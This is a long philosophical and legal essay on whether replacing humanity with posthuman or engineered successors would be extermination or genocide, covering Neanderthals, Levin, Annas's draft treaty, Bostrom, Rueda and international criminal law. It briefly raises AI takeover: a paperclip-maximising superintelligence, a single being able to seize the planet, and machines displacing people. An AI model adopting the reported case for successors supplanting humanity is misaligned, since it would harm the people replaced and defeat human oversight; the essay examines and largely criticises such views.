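Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their lands. Some of their DNA survives in people today. Geneticists estimate that it makes up about 1 to 2 per cent of the DNA of people whose ancestors come from outside Africa, and an average of about 0.3 per cent for people in Africa. Most of the interbreeding that left this DNA happened roughly 50,000 to 43,000 years ago. Different people carry different fragments, which together cover at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome.

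That makes the Neanderthals a branch that partly rejoined the line it had left. Some biologists even count them as a subspecies of *Homo sapiens*, because the two groups could have fertile children. But the surviving DNA does not reveal how many Neanderthals were absorbed and how many simply died out. If 2,000 of them had joined a population of 98,000 modern humans and everyone had bred at the same rate, their descendants would have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. The figure would be the same if another 48,000 Neanderthals had died without descendants. (Natural selection has since removed some of the Neanderthal DNA, so the original share was probably higher.)

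A population that absorbed another did not always last, either. A man who lived in what is now Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. His population seems to have left few descendants, if any, among Europeans today.

Researchers still disagree about why the rest of the Neanderthals disappeared. Modern humans may have competed with them for game and shelter, and the climate swung sharply between cold and mild. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered and often inbred groups, which a few bad years or an unlucky run of births could wipe out. These explanations can all be partly true, and none requires a massacre. A population of 10,000 that shrank by 2 per cent each generation would fall to one member in about 11,000 years, and hardly anyone would notice the decline in their lifetime. Archaeologists have found little direct evidence that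 modern humans killed Neanderthals in large numbers.

If that picture is right, the Neanderthals were replaced but not exterminated, because nobody set out to destroy them. But their replacement was not like a child growing up. A Neanderthal woman who had children with a newcomer contributed to the population that followed. If a band starved without descendants because newcomers had taken the deer, the change caused those deaths, whether or not anybody intended them. The survival of Neanderthal variants of immune genes in some people today does little to make up for that.

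### Levin's paradox of change

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, an essay for Noema magazine, the biologist Michael Levin describes a paradox that every species faces. A species must change to avoid extinction, but changing turns it into a different species. He thinks minds face the same paradox, since a person must change to learn but may then no longer be the earlier self. His answer, which he develops in *Self-Improvising Memory* (2024), is to think of a self as a process rather than a thing.

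Levin's main example is the caterpillar. Its brain largely breaks down and rebuilds itself during metamorphosis, yet the butterfly keeps some of what the caterpillar learned in training. A caterpillar might learn to crawl towards leaves when it sees a certain colour, but the butterfly flies and wants nectar, so it can't use that lesson unchanged. Levin argues that the useful core of the memory survives, and the new brain reinterprets it for the new body. He suggests that evolution works in a similar way, if we think of a whole lineage as one agent and its DNA as that agent's memory.

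Levin is wrong that the paradox rests on "pure logic". Whether a species that doesn't change will die out depends on its surroundings, and horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body for well over a hundred million years. The other half of the paradox rests on confusing exact likeness with numerical identity. If Hull is right, a species that has changed can still be the same species. Levin's own answer comes close to this, since a process can continue while everything in it changes. He also says he has given the strongest versions of his claims, and that a more moderate view may prove more useful.

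In *Multi-Scale Longevity* (2026), Léo Pio-Lopez and Levin are more tentative. Discussing whether bodies deteriorate because they have finished growing and have no further goal, they write that "perhaps, the only way to persist is to change". They also imagine a butterfly that feels at best a passing kinship with caterpillars, and ask which of the two a life-extending treatment should benefit. They think people who could choose their own bodies might turn humanity into many different species with a shared culture. The gradual change of a single line is no guide to branching on that scale.

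The Noema essay also goes beyond persistence. Levin writes that the best long-term outcome he could hope for is for intelligent, creative and compassionate beings with meaningful lives to supplant humanity. He asks readers who they would want to be "edged out by", and attributes the refusal to accept any replacement partly to "a weird allegiance to bloodlines". None of this follows from the paradox. A butterfly does not edge out a caterpillar, because the caterpillar becomes the butterfly. A species persists through change by continuing the bloodline, to which Levin thinks we should not be loyal. Without the bloodline, he is left with an argument like Morton's, that we should welcome successors who share the best of our values. That may be a good argument, but it is about what is worth having in the future, not whether humanity would survive.

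Levin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligences*, makes the case at greater length. *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought* attacks his version. It is an unsigned page on Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes legal and economic deterrents to catastrophic risks. The page denies that a universe without human beings could be valuable by any common-sense moral standard, but this is more an assertion than an argument. A better objection is that Levin never mentions the danger of a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips. He hopes for compassionate successors, so he is not committed to welcoming that machine, but his hope does not make compassionate successors more likely.

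The critic also accuses Levin of treating replacement as inevitable, and quotes him as writing that certain beings "absolutely will supplant us", adding in brackets that these beings are engineered minds. In the Noema essay, very similar wording appears in a riddle whose answer is "our children", so the quotation is probably about children, who do outlive and succeed their parents. The paper's abstract does call the arrival of unconventional bodies and minds inevitable, but they could arrive without replacing anyone. In Noema's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin suspects that dread of an uncertain future often drives the outrage at his wider field. Even if he is right about the motive, the objection about paperclips still needs an answer.

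### Slow change and fast change

The gradual case shows that a species can end without anyone exterminating it. But a slow change can be as bad as a quick one. If a government allowed only people with approved genes to have children, the change might take ten generations, each much like the one before, and the government would still have deliberately brought a group to an end. A quick change could also be innocent. If every couple on Earth freely chose to have children of a new species, and those children looked after their parents, the replacement would be complete within about a century without necessarily causing any deaths.

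Gradual change also makes it harder to judge whether people agreed to it. In *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves*, the blogger divergentfractal imagines people crossing the boundary "one upgrade at a time", first with a new joint, then an artificial memory, then a lifespan of centuries. No single upgrade ends humanity, and "the last human may never die". But workers would adopt the upgrades partly because their rivals had, and a device that altered someone's memories and emotions could also alter which upgrade they wanted next. Everyone might agree to every step without anyone agreeing to the result. A company or government that planned the whole series would have to answer for that, whereas nobody has to answer for it in natural evolution because nobody planned it.

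Slow change does keep the old kind and the new kind from living at the same time. The women at the two ends of the line never compete for land, and neither can outvote or starve the other, because one died two million years before the other was born. Neighbouring generations do overlap, but they are too alike to form separate groups, so the separate-group objection does not apply. If the same change took place within a century, people of the older kind would still be alive when the newer kind took over, and how they fared would depend on how the newcomers chose to treat them.

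## Unenhanced and enhanced humans living side by side

In 2002, the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a treaty to stop anyone from creating a new human species, because they feared that the old and new species could not live together in peace. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) is mainly about cloning and inheritable genetic alteration, which means changing an egg, sperm or embryo so that the change passes to the child and the child's descendants. If some parents used such techniques and others refused or could not afford them, enhanced and unenhanced children would grow up in the same towns. They would be neighbours, and possibly rivals, rather than earlier and later stages of one thing, as a child and an adult are.

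### From a shared species to a first strike

The lawyers' argument has four steps:

1. Human rights rest on the fact that all people belong to one species.
2. Inheritable alteration could produce people who belong to a different one.
3. The new species would probably look down on the old one, which might in turn see the new species as a threat.
4. The new species might then enslave or slaughter the old, or the old might strike first.

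They support the claim about rights by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the idea of crimes against humanity, which are acts such as slavery and genocide that concern the welfare of the whole species. They expect cloning to lead to a new species. Once doctors could copy people, they would try to make "better" children by altering the copied cell nucleus. The biologist Lee Silver had already predicted that parents seeking an advantage for their children would eventually split humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

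The article covers the danger in one short paragraph, in its section on why the world needed a treaty at once. Posthumans would probably regard normal humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Normal humans, if they could, might kill the posthumans before being killed or enslaved themselves. Annas and colleagues conclude that this potential for genocide makes species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

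George Annas had made the same argument two years earlier, with more history behind it. Annas (2000), in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, described how Spanish conquerors called the Aztecs and Incas heathens to justify subjugating them, and how the Allies called the Japanese "monkey men" during the Second World War. He inferred that enhanced people would become "the other", and that either they or the normal humans would try to control or destroy the rest. (In a book of 2005, he called this danger "genetic genocide".)

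Annas did not assume that the enhanced would win. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men*, a race engineered to fly becomes so absorbed in flying that it neglects its work on the ground. The fliers stop killing their wingless infants and leave the thinking and work to them. The wingless eventually take over and sterilise the fliers, and the last fliers throw themselves into a volcano.

The real cases show how readily people kill those they regard as outsiders. But belonging to the same species as the Spaniards did not protect the Aztecs. Annas could answer that governments began to treat common humanity as a basis for rights only after 1945, and that a biological divide would undo that progress. If he is right, the danger depends on what people believe about one another, not on how many species there are.

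### The draft treaty

The Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species took shape at a conference at Boston University in September 2001. According to its preamble, creating a new species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". The preamble also expresses concern that other people might deny the altered people their rights. Six articles follow:

- **Article 1** would oblige states to take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy or other form of gestation with intentionally and inheritably modified embryos or reproductive cells.
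- **Article 2** would oblige them to do the same for cloning.
- **Article 3** would require national oversight of facilities that assist reproduction or work with human embryos, eggs or sperm, to ensure informed consent, safety and ethical standards.
- **Article 4** would set up a Conference of the Parties and a Secretariat to oversee the treaty.
- **Article 5** would forbid reservations, so no state could join and opt out of part of it.
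- **Article 6** defines the technical terms, such as "embryo" and "reproductive cell".

Annas and colleagues also wanted to make two acts international crimes: starting a pregnancy to create a clone and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They thought the International Criminal Court should try these crimes but doubted it could do so soon.

They were also unusually definite that no scientist, company or country has the right to decide to change the species, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could do so democratically. The United Nations was the only such body they could identify, though even a UN vote for the change would not mean that a minority who refused it had consented.

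Article 1 covers far more than the argument for it requires. Parents who corrected one letter of DNA to spare their child a fatal disease would be breaking the law, even though the child would clearly not be a new species. Annas had proposed a more flexible treaty in 2000. It would have banned alterations that made someone unrecognisable as human or unable to have children with a human, such as wings, gills or an artificial chromosome, as well as techniques such as cloning that made a basic human trait optional. An international agency could have approved exceptions. The 2002 draft is also too narrow if the danger is that people will have neighbours far more powerful than themselves. It covers only changes that children would inherit, so it would not prevent adults from becoming posthuman through drugs or brain implants.

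No worldwide treaty of this kind exists. According to *Heritable human genome editing*, which surveys the law on the subject, the clearest prohibition in human rights law is an absolute one in a 1997 Council of Europe convention. The convention binds only the countries that have joined it, and many have not.

### Would the two groups fight?

Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that any society risks one group deciding to enslave or kill another. Modern societies control that risk with laws and institutions, which work even though some citizens are far stronger or cleverer than others. He also doubted that there would be two camps. One person might have a better memory, another a stronger immune system and a third no enhancement at all, so the abilities of enhanced and unenhanced people would overlap. He noted that the tallest 90 per cent of the population do not gang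 up on the shortest 10 per cent, although they already could.

Height is a reassuring example of a difference between people because it hardly matters in politics. Most families have both tall and short members, and tall people would gain nothing by killing their short relatives. But people have organised themselves by race and religion, and in Nazi Germany the institutions that should have protected citizens helped to murder them. Enhancement would be more like height if it were cheap and varied, and more like caste if enhanced people went to their own schools, married one another and passed their advantages on to their children.

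Bostrom accepts that discrimination for or against modified people could become a serious problem. He also discusses an extreme case, in which someone creates, or becomes, a being so capable that it could take over the planet alone or with a few others. He says the creator would have a duty to ensure that the being had humane inclinations. His argument about institutions does not address this case, because a police force cannot restrain a being that could defeat it.

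In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (2025), Aleksandra Kornienko, who works in philosophy and biology in Vienna, doubts that enhancement would create a second species. Two people typically differ at about three million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, or one in every thousand. By her figures, a modern human and a Neanderthal differed at about three times as many. Even if six million differences were enough for a new species, she thinks parents who wanted to enhance their children would be very unlikely to reach that number.

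Counting letters is a crude test, and Kornienko accepts that reproductive isolation, in which something keeps two groups from having children together, often matters more. Distance can isolate groups, but people on different continents lived apart for many thousands of years and remained one species. Differences in looks and behaviour can isolate groups faster. Finches that flew to a new island in the Galápagos bred with the local birds, and their offspring had such large beaks that they could not attract local mates. Within two generations, their descendants were breeding only with one another. Enhanced people might similarly find everyone else unattractive, but it is hard to imagine that no enhanced person would ever marry an unenhanced one.

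Scientists could also deliberately prevent the two groups from interbreeding, by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other or by rearranging chromosomes so that mixed embryos could not develop. But parents would have little reason to want a child who could not have children with most of the population. Parents would also want different traits for their children, such as musical talent, athletic strength, kindness or the ruthlessness to succeed on Wall Street, so enhanced people would not share a common set of genes. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could produce a new species.

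If Kornienko is right, the conceptual form of the separate-group objection fails for enhancements that parents choose freely, because enhanced people would still be *Homo sapiens*. Her argument doesn't refute the predictive form. She points out that racists have long treated other people as a different subspecies without any genetic reason, and that the public might see enhanced people the same way.

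She therefore offers another argument, based on how exceptional people behave. Academic mathematicians reason far better than the average person, and professional basketball players are far taller and stronger. Members of each group have plenty of chances to meet one another, but neither group has started a supremacist movement. People who join such movements are more often poor, badly educated and low in status.

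This is only weak evidence about enhanced people. Mathematicians cannot simply pass their ability on to their children, whereas hereditary aristocrats did pass on their rank, and many denied commoners equal rights for centuries. And if supremacism mostly attracts people who feel left behind, the unenhanced may be more likely to turn violent, which is the first strike that Annas and colleagues feared.

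Kornienko also doubts that a ban would stop a totalitarian regime. A government ruthless enough to control who has children would ignore the ban, although it would have to wait about twenty years for its super-soldiers to grow up. She takes some comfort from the Chinese authorities' prosecution of the scientist responsible for the first gene-edited babies, born in China in 2018. But one prosecution is weak evidence of what a government would do with a programme of its own.

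The unenhanced could also disappear without violence. Kornienko quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who presumed that unimproved humans would "die out, or become unimportant" because they could not compete. If everyone starts out unenhanced and half of the unenhanced couples in each generation choose to have enhanced children, fewer than 1 per cent of people will be unenhanced after seven generations, assuming that the two groups never intermarry and have families of the same size.

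Nobody would have died because of the change, and every couple with enhanced children would have chosen it for them. But about 62 million people would still be unenhanced, and they would depend on the goodwill of everyone else. *Homo sapiens* could end without a victim if enhanced people left them alone and their grandchildren later chose enhancement. But even after two peaceful centuries, it would be an extermination if enhanced people deliberately took the land and work they needed to survive.

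### Do rights depend on being human?

Fenton (2007), in *Genetic Enhancement*, argues that Annas's appeal to human rights adds little to the debate. People often treat human rights as overriding other considerations, so that a technology that violates them must be banned. But Fenton thinks Annas fails to show that enhancement would violate anybody's rights. A girl does not lose a right because the boy next door has a better memory. If he later enslaves her, he violates her rights, but slavery is already wrong whoever practises it. The appeal to rights therefore gives no reason to ban enhancement unless there are other grounds for believing the prediction of violence.

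*Humanism for personhood*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, disputes the claim that rights depend on belonging to the human species. It calls this view "human-racism" and bases rights on being a person instead. Bostrom similarly argues that posthumans could have dignity, both as a right to basic respect and as a kind of excellence. He rejects the fear that humans would lose moral status if posthumans gained it. When Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, those who already had it did not lose it.

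The draft Convention itself supports him on this. Its preamble treats the rights of altered people as a concern, which makes sense only if they should have rights, even as a new species. Rights therefore cannot depend entirely on belonging to the old species.

These replies address the concept of rights, not the prediction. Posthumans might still ignore human rights that they ought to respect, and might even believe they were entitled to. Many people think that humans have a higher moral status than mice and may therefore sacrifice them in medical research. If moral status keeps rising with mental capacity, posthumans could make the same argument about us. The argument would fail if everyone above a certain level of reason and self-awareness had the same status, just as every adult citizen has one vote regardless of intelligence. But humans would need the posthumans to accept that view. Humans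 could avoid the problem by not creating such beings, unless they have a duty to create them.

### A duty to make way for posthumans

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda (2022) examines whether there is such a duty. Rueda first explains how a new species might arise. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 can delete, replace or insert genes, and later generations inherit any changes made to eggs, sperm or early embryos. Over a very long time, radical changes, perhaps including genes from other animals, could add up until humans and posthumans were reproductively isolated, meaning they could no longer have viable children together.

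Kornienko objects that Rueda never shows this could happen. Her objection is reasonable if parents are choosing enhancements one child at a time, but Rueda is discussing a deliberate programme to create a new species. Kornienko's own exception for governments that control reproduction allows for a programme like that.

Rueda starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which requires prospective parents to choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of the best life. Rueda extends this from couples to humanity. Most people want humanity to have descendants. If posthumans would have better lives than humans, perhaps those descendants should be posthuman. He calls the result the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what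 came before.

On a classical utilitarian view, this duty could extend to human extinction. Rueda supposes that a posthuman life contains twice as much welfare as a human one. Six billion posthumans would then have more total welfare than ten billion humans, and the difference would grow over millions of years. Causing our own extinction for their sake might be "the ultimate altruistic act".

Some utilitarians would object that only existing preferences count, and posthumans who do not exist have none. Rueda answers with the philosopher R. M. Hare's point that an older sort of utilitarian would also count the interest that possible happy people have in existing.

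Even so, extinction does not follow from the principle alone. If each human life counts as one unit of welfare and each posthuman life as two, ten billion humans and six billion posthumans together have 22 billion units, compared with 12 billion for the posthumans alone. A utilitarian has a reason to want humans gone only if they use resources that would produce more welfare if posthumans had them. "Altruistic" is also the wrong word if some people refuse, because the majority would be giving up the minority's future as well as its own.

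Rueda rejects the principle for three reasons, one of which he calls the replacement problem. Large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably coexist, and one group might dominate or try to annihilate the other. A supporter could reply that a world with both is still better than a world without posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle aims to replace humans completely, so a mixed world would not satisfy it.

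Rueda's answer shows the greatest danger of the principle. A government that accepted it in this form would regard every community that chose to remain human as unfinished work. It might begin with persuasion and free clinics, but if these failed, it would still have a reason to go further.

Rueda's next objection concerns justice between generations. Living people would make sacrifices for benefits that only posthumans would enjoy. Money spent on enhancement could not be used to fight poverty or climate change, and animals would suffer in the research. A supporter could say that enhanced humans would benefit along the way, and that posthumans might be happy enough to justify the sacrifices. Rueda replies that posthumans may never exist, since an asteroid, an ecological collapse or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.

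Uncertainty alone won't deter a determined utilitarian, because a 1 per cent chance of a benefit 10,000 times as large as the loss is still worth 100 times the loss on average. The fairness objection is harder to answer, because the people who lose are not the ones who benefit.

Rueda's last objection, which he calls the alignment problem, is that posthumans might not value what we want to give them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover warned against planning utopias for later generations, who probably won't share our values. Agar goes further in *Humanity's End* (2010), which Rueda quotes, arguing that experiences and ways of life that one species properly values "may lack value for the members of another species". A human might treasure a long marriage or a first marathon, while a posthuman could find no value in either without being mistaken.

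A supporter could point out that people already improve the lives of animals without sharing their values. Rueda replies that scientists can study what animals prefer, whereas posthumans do not exist yet and might have their own ideas about how to live. Bostrom argues that humans already value health, intelligence and long life, so they have reason to want much more of them. Rueda responds that transhumanists themselves compare humans trying to imagine posthuman abilities with chimpanzees trying to imagine human ones. Posthumans might also be dissatisfied with their lives and seek extinction in favour of something better still, and so on without end.

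If Agar is right, the two groups could come into conflict without either being wrong about what is good. Humans might want to keep a forest to walk in, and posthumans might want the land for something that no human could appreciate. Agar's view would also undermine Rueda's utilitarian sum, which assumes a single scale on which a posthuman life scores two and a human life scores one. Without that scale, posthumans could not claim the forest on the ground that their lives were better. But humans could not prove that they should keep it either, so the two sides would have to bargain or fight.

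### Siding with one's own species

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that humans could properly take their own side. In *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study human history. They conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better if they removed us. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

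Williams thinks that humans matter to humans. He does not claim that they matter most to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the example of a person trapped in a burning building. That a human being is inside is enough reason to help, and nobody first asks how intelligent the person is.

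The aliens' good intentions are important to the example. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an article by Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, applies Williams's question to a malevolent species that attacks the Earth. Nearly everyone would resist such an attack, so that version tests very little. Williams thinks we could side with humanity even if his aliens are right that the universe would be better off without us. If they killed us, it would be extermination despite their good intentions, because they would cause deaths without anyone's agreement, nothing that came afterwards would continue humanity, and they would have decided the matter based on the interests of the wider universe.

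Savulescu replied to Williams in a 2009 essay subtitled "What do we owe the gods?" Grau discusses several of his objections in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). One is that Williams underestimates how much loyalty to a species resembles racism and sexism, since a white supremacist could also ask "Which side are you on?" Another is that species membership is arbitrary, so it is no better a basis for special treatment than blood group.

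Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory, internalism about reasons. On this theory, a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. Someone who cared nothing for humanity might then have no reason to side with it, while a racist's loyalty to his race could give him reasons to side with it.

Grau defends Williams against these complaints. Patrone, who considers Savulescu's attack the most thorough, also defends Williams in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013). Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism. He argued that racists rarely treat someone's colour as a sufficient reason and usually add false claims about the group's intelligence or character, whereas "He's a human being" does not need that kind of support.

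This is a good answer when the alternative is to treat people and mice alike, but it works less well against enhanced people. Unlike a mouse, an enhanced woman could ask why her neighbours deserved more protection than she did. If Kornienko is right, she could add that she is human too. Her unenhanced parents would struggle to answer Williams's question, since they would have family on both sides. Loyalty to humanity is a reason to resist aliens who want to remove us, but it does not justify a first strike against people's enhanced children.

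Savulescu's conclusion also concerns only creating and rescuing posthumans. He thinks posthumans could have better and longer lives than ours. As Rueda reports, he adds that this could give us a reason to rescue them, or to bring them into existence, instead of continuing our own line. Creating posthumans instead of having human children would kill nobody. Saving a posthuman from a fire before a human would leave someone to die, but only because the rescuer could not save both. Williams's aliens plan to remove people who would otherwise go on living. Someone could therefore agree with Savulescu about which lives to create, and even about whom to rescue first, and still fight the aliens.

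## What international law counts as extermination and genocide

Extermination and genocide are separate crimes in international law. A prosecutor has to prove different things for each, and a replacement of humanity could amount to one, both or neither. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over human beings, so it could not try Williams's benevolent aliens for extermination. It could try a person who carried out their plan, and the aliens' good reasons would be no defence.

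### Extermination

Extermination is one of the crimes against humanity in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the court. In the text that the International Criminal Court (2021) publishes, a crime against humanity is any of eleven acts, such as murder or torture, that someone knowingly commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A companion document, the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, breaks each crime into parts. For extermination there are four, which also appear in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law:

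1. The accused killed at least one person, either directly or through conditions of life calculated to destroy part of a population.
2. The killing was a mass killing of civilians, or belonged to one.
3. The accused acted as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.
4. The accused knew this or intended it.

An "attack" is a series of such acts that carries out the policy of a state or organisation, and it need not involve soldiers. The state or organisation must actively encourage the attack, although in exceptional cases deliberate inaction is enough. "Conditions of life" include a lack of food or medicine, so a government that gave a region's farmland to machines in order to starve the people there could be guilty even if it used no weapons.

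The crime of extermination is narrower than the everyday word in that it requires a policy, so a lone scientist who released a deadly virus would probably not be guilty of it, however many people died. It is also broader in some ways, since the victims need not share a nationality or religion and the killers need not wipe out a whole group. In 1998, the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a mayor, of both genocide and extermination, and its judges distinguished extermination from murder by its scale. That scale can be fairly small. In 2009, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Lukić of extermination for locking about 60 people in a house and setting it on fire.

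The accused must also have meant to cause the deaths or known that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges interpret such knowledge as virtual certainty. Company directors who built a machine while believing it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be extremely reckless, but they would not meet that standard.

### Genocide

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) protects four kinds of group: national, ethnical, racial and religious. Under Article II, genocide is any of five acts that someone commits with intent to destroy such a group, "in whole or in part", "as such":

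- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

The Rome Statute repeats this definition. Only the first act requires a death, and either of the last two could end a group without one.

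According to a legal text from the Commonwealth, other crimes against humanity require only that the accused intend the act itself and know that it belongs to a wider attack. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy the group "as such", which means that the accused targets people because they belong to it. A gang that kills a hundred villagers of one religion to steal their cattle has not committed genocide if it would have killed any other owners just as readily. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, a single victim is enough for genocide if the act fits a clear pattern of similar acts or could destroy the group by itself.

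Intent is often the most disputed element of genocide. *Reading Lemkin Today* (2025) describes the reaction to an Amnesty International report that accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. Critics replied that Israel's actions were legitimate self-defence, limited to securing the country and recovering hostages.

The Commonwealth text attributes the definition of genocide to its drafters' preoccupation with the Nazi extermination of the Jews. The definition poorly fits a conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people. Akayesu's judges described a racial group as one with shared hereditary physical traits, often linked to a region, so people with inherited enhancements might qualify. But in 2007 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held that a protected group must have positive characteristics of its own, so "non-Serbs" did not count. "The unenhanced" probably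 wouldn't either, because they share only a lack of enhancements. If each side tried to wipe out the other, as Annas feared, perhaps only the unenhanced would be committing genocide, though both sides could be guilty of extermination.

### Why the drafters left out culture

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, thought that destroying a people's language, religion and institutions could destroy the people, even if many of them survived. An early draft of the Genocide Convention included cultural genocide, which covered acts such as banning a group's language or destroying its libraries. In October 1948, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly voted 25 to 16 to drop cultural genocide from the draft.

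Some delegates found the idea of cultural genocide too vague, or thought it belonged in human rights agreements that protected minorities. The Danish delegate thought it disproportionate for one treaty to cover both gas chambers and the closing of libraries. Several countries also had policies of assimilating Indigenous peoples or immigrants, which the proposed article might have made criminal.

Judges have followed the committee's decision. In 2001, the Yugoslav tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić over the massacre at Srebrenica and held that genocide means physical or biological destruction. An attack on a group's mosques may be evidence of intent, but it is not genocide in itself. By the same reasoning, people who had arranged for everyone's death would be no less guilty if machines preserved human culture, and successors who suppressed every human language but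 left the speakers unharmed would not be committing genocide by doing so.

The ban on transferring children comes closest to protecting a culture, and it is awkward for the identity analogy. A child taken from one people and given to another survives, may even thrive, and is still the same person as an adult. But the transfer is genocide if the officials responsible meant to destroy the people the child came from. During the Second World War, Nazi officials took Polish children they considered racially valuable and placed them with German families to be raised as Germans, believing that the children were growing into something better.

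Under the *Elements of Crimes*, "forcibly" transferring children includes using threats, psychological oppression or abuse of power, as well as physical force. A government that pressured one nation's parents into giving up their children, so that posthumans could enhance and raise them, might therefore be committing genocide even if every child lived to 200.

### Three replacements

Imagine three ways in which a government might replace humanity with engineered successors who are wiser, kinder and healthier than any human being.

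In the first case, the government spreads a virus to kill everyone, and the successors move in afterwards. This meets all four elements of extermination, since officials kill people on a vast scale, under a government policy and with full knowledge of it. Genocide is harder to establish because humanity is not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who means to kill all human beings means to kill all Armenians and all Sikhs, since every protected group is part of humanity. The defence would answer that the government chose its victims for being human, not for being Sikh, and so did not intend to destroy Sikhs "as such". The defence might well win, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret definitions strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. An acquittal for genocide would make little difference to the accused, because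 extermination carries the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

If the plan succeeded, no court would be left to try the officials. But the Statute also criminalizes attempts once someone has taken a substantial step, so police could arrest the officials before they released the virus. If the successors did the killing, the court could not try them if they were machines. It might accept biological posthumans as persons, but it has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, so it could not try a population created less than 18 years earlier.

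In the second replacement, the government secretly adds a drug to the water supply that makes everyone permanently infertile, and the successors look after the ageing humans until the last of them dies peacefully. The government has attacked civilians as a matter of policy, but extermination also requires a killing, and it has killed no one. It has committed the fourth genocidal act, imposing measures to prevent births, but it lacks the intent to destroy a protected group as long as it treats everyone alike. If it had drugged only one people's water in order to end that people, it would have committed genocide even though the drug killed no one.

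The officials would still be guilty of enforced sterilisation, a separate crime against humanity. They might also be guilty of extermination if they had left the last generation to fend for itself. With no younger people to grow food or staff hospitals, many would die sooner, and if the government had planned those deaths, the missing element of extermination would be present. But if the successors care for everyone, the government can deliberately end the species without committing extermination or genocide.

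In the third replacement, people freely stop having children because they would rather have the successors follow them. This has none of the elements that define either crime, because nobody kills or attacks anyone or imposes anything. Whether people would be right to make that choice is a moral question. The political theorist McKinnon (2017) considers a similar case in *Endangering Humanity*, in which most people come to agree with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and humanity is close to extinction within a century. She argues that people who stop having children do not violate others' right to security. If they did, people would have a duty to have children, which would conflict with their freedom not to. They would even owe that duty to themselves, since they too would suffer from the population collapse.

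A prosecutor would want to know how freely people had chosen not to have children. The judges in Akayesu held that measures to prevent births can be mental as well as physical, as when a woman who has been raped then refuses to have children. A government that evicted anyone who became pregnant would be imposing such a measure, even if the couples it frightened made the decision themselves.

### A better successor is no defence

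Under the Rome Statute, the main grounds for excluding criminal responsibility are mental illness, intoxication, self-defence and duress. Judges may accept other grounds that already exist in law, but the merit of those who replace the victims is not a recognised ground. A sincere belief that mass killing is lawful does not generally excuse it, and neither do orders, because orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

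A person with a good motive can still intend to destroy a group. In 2001, appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal held in the Goran Jelisić case that someone may have a personal motive for genocide, such as money or power, and still have genocidal intent. The same reasoning applies to someone who wipes out a people to make room for kinder beings.

Duress is the only one of these defences that involves weighing one harm against another. It covers someone who acts under a threat of imminent death or serious injury and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid. A utilitarian who killed eight billion people for the sake of trillions of happy posthumans could not rely on it, because the non-existence of those posthumans threatens nobody with death. Self-defence is also limited to a proportionate response to an imminent and unlawful use of force, so unenhanced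 people could not strike first merely because they expected their neighbours' children to enslave them one day.

Destroying part of a population is enough for extermination, and intending to destroy part of a protected group is enough for genocide. A defendant who used the identity analogy to argue that humanity still exists in its successor would therefore also fail. The Rwanda tribunal convicted Akayesu even though the Tutsi still exist as a people.

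### Proposals for a new crime

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a separate crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. It argues that omnicide differs in important ways from genocide and crimes against humanity, and is not a special case of either. It also argues that a convention is urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could enable many states and other actors to cause human extinction on their own. The case of the lone scientist supports creating a separate crime, since omnicide could apply without any state or organisational policy. Unlike the species-preservation treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted, the new crime would punish people for destroying humanity, not for creating a successor.

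The drafters would have to define "humanity" carefully. Omnicide is the destruction of humanity as a whole, so a defendant could claim that humanity had survived in another form and cite the many futurists who define the word that broadly. Referring to *Homo sapiens* instead would rule out this defense. The drafters would also have to specify whether preventing all births counts as destruction.

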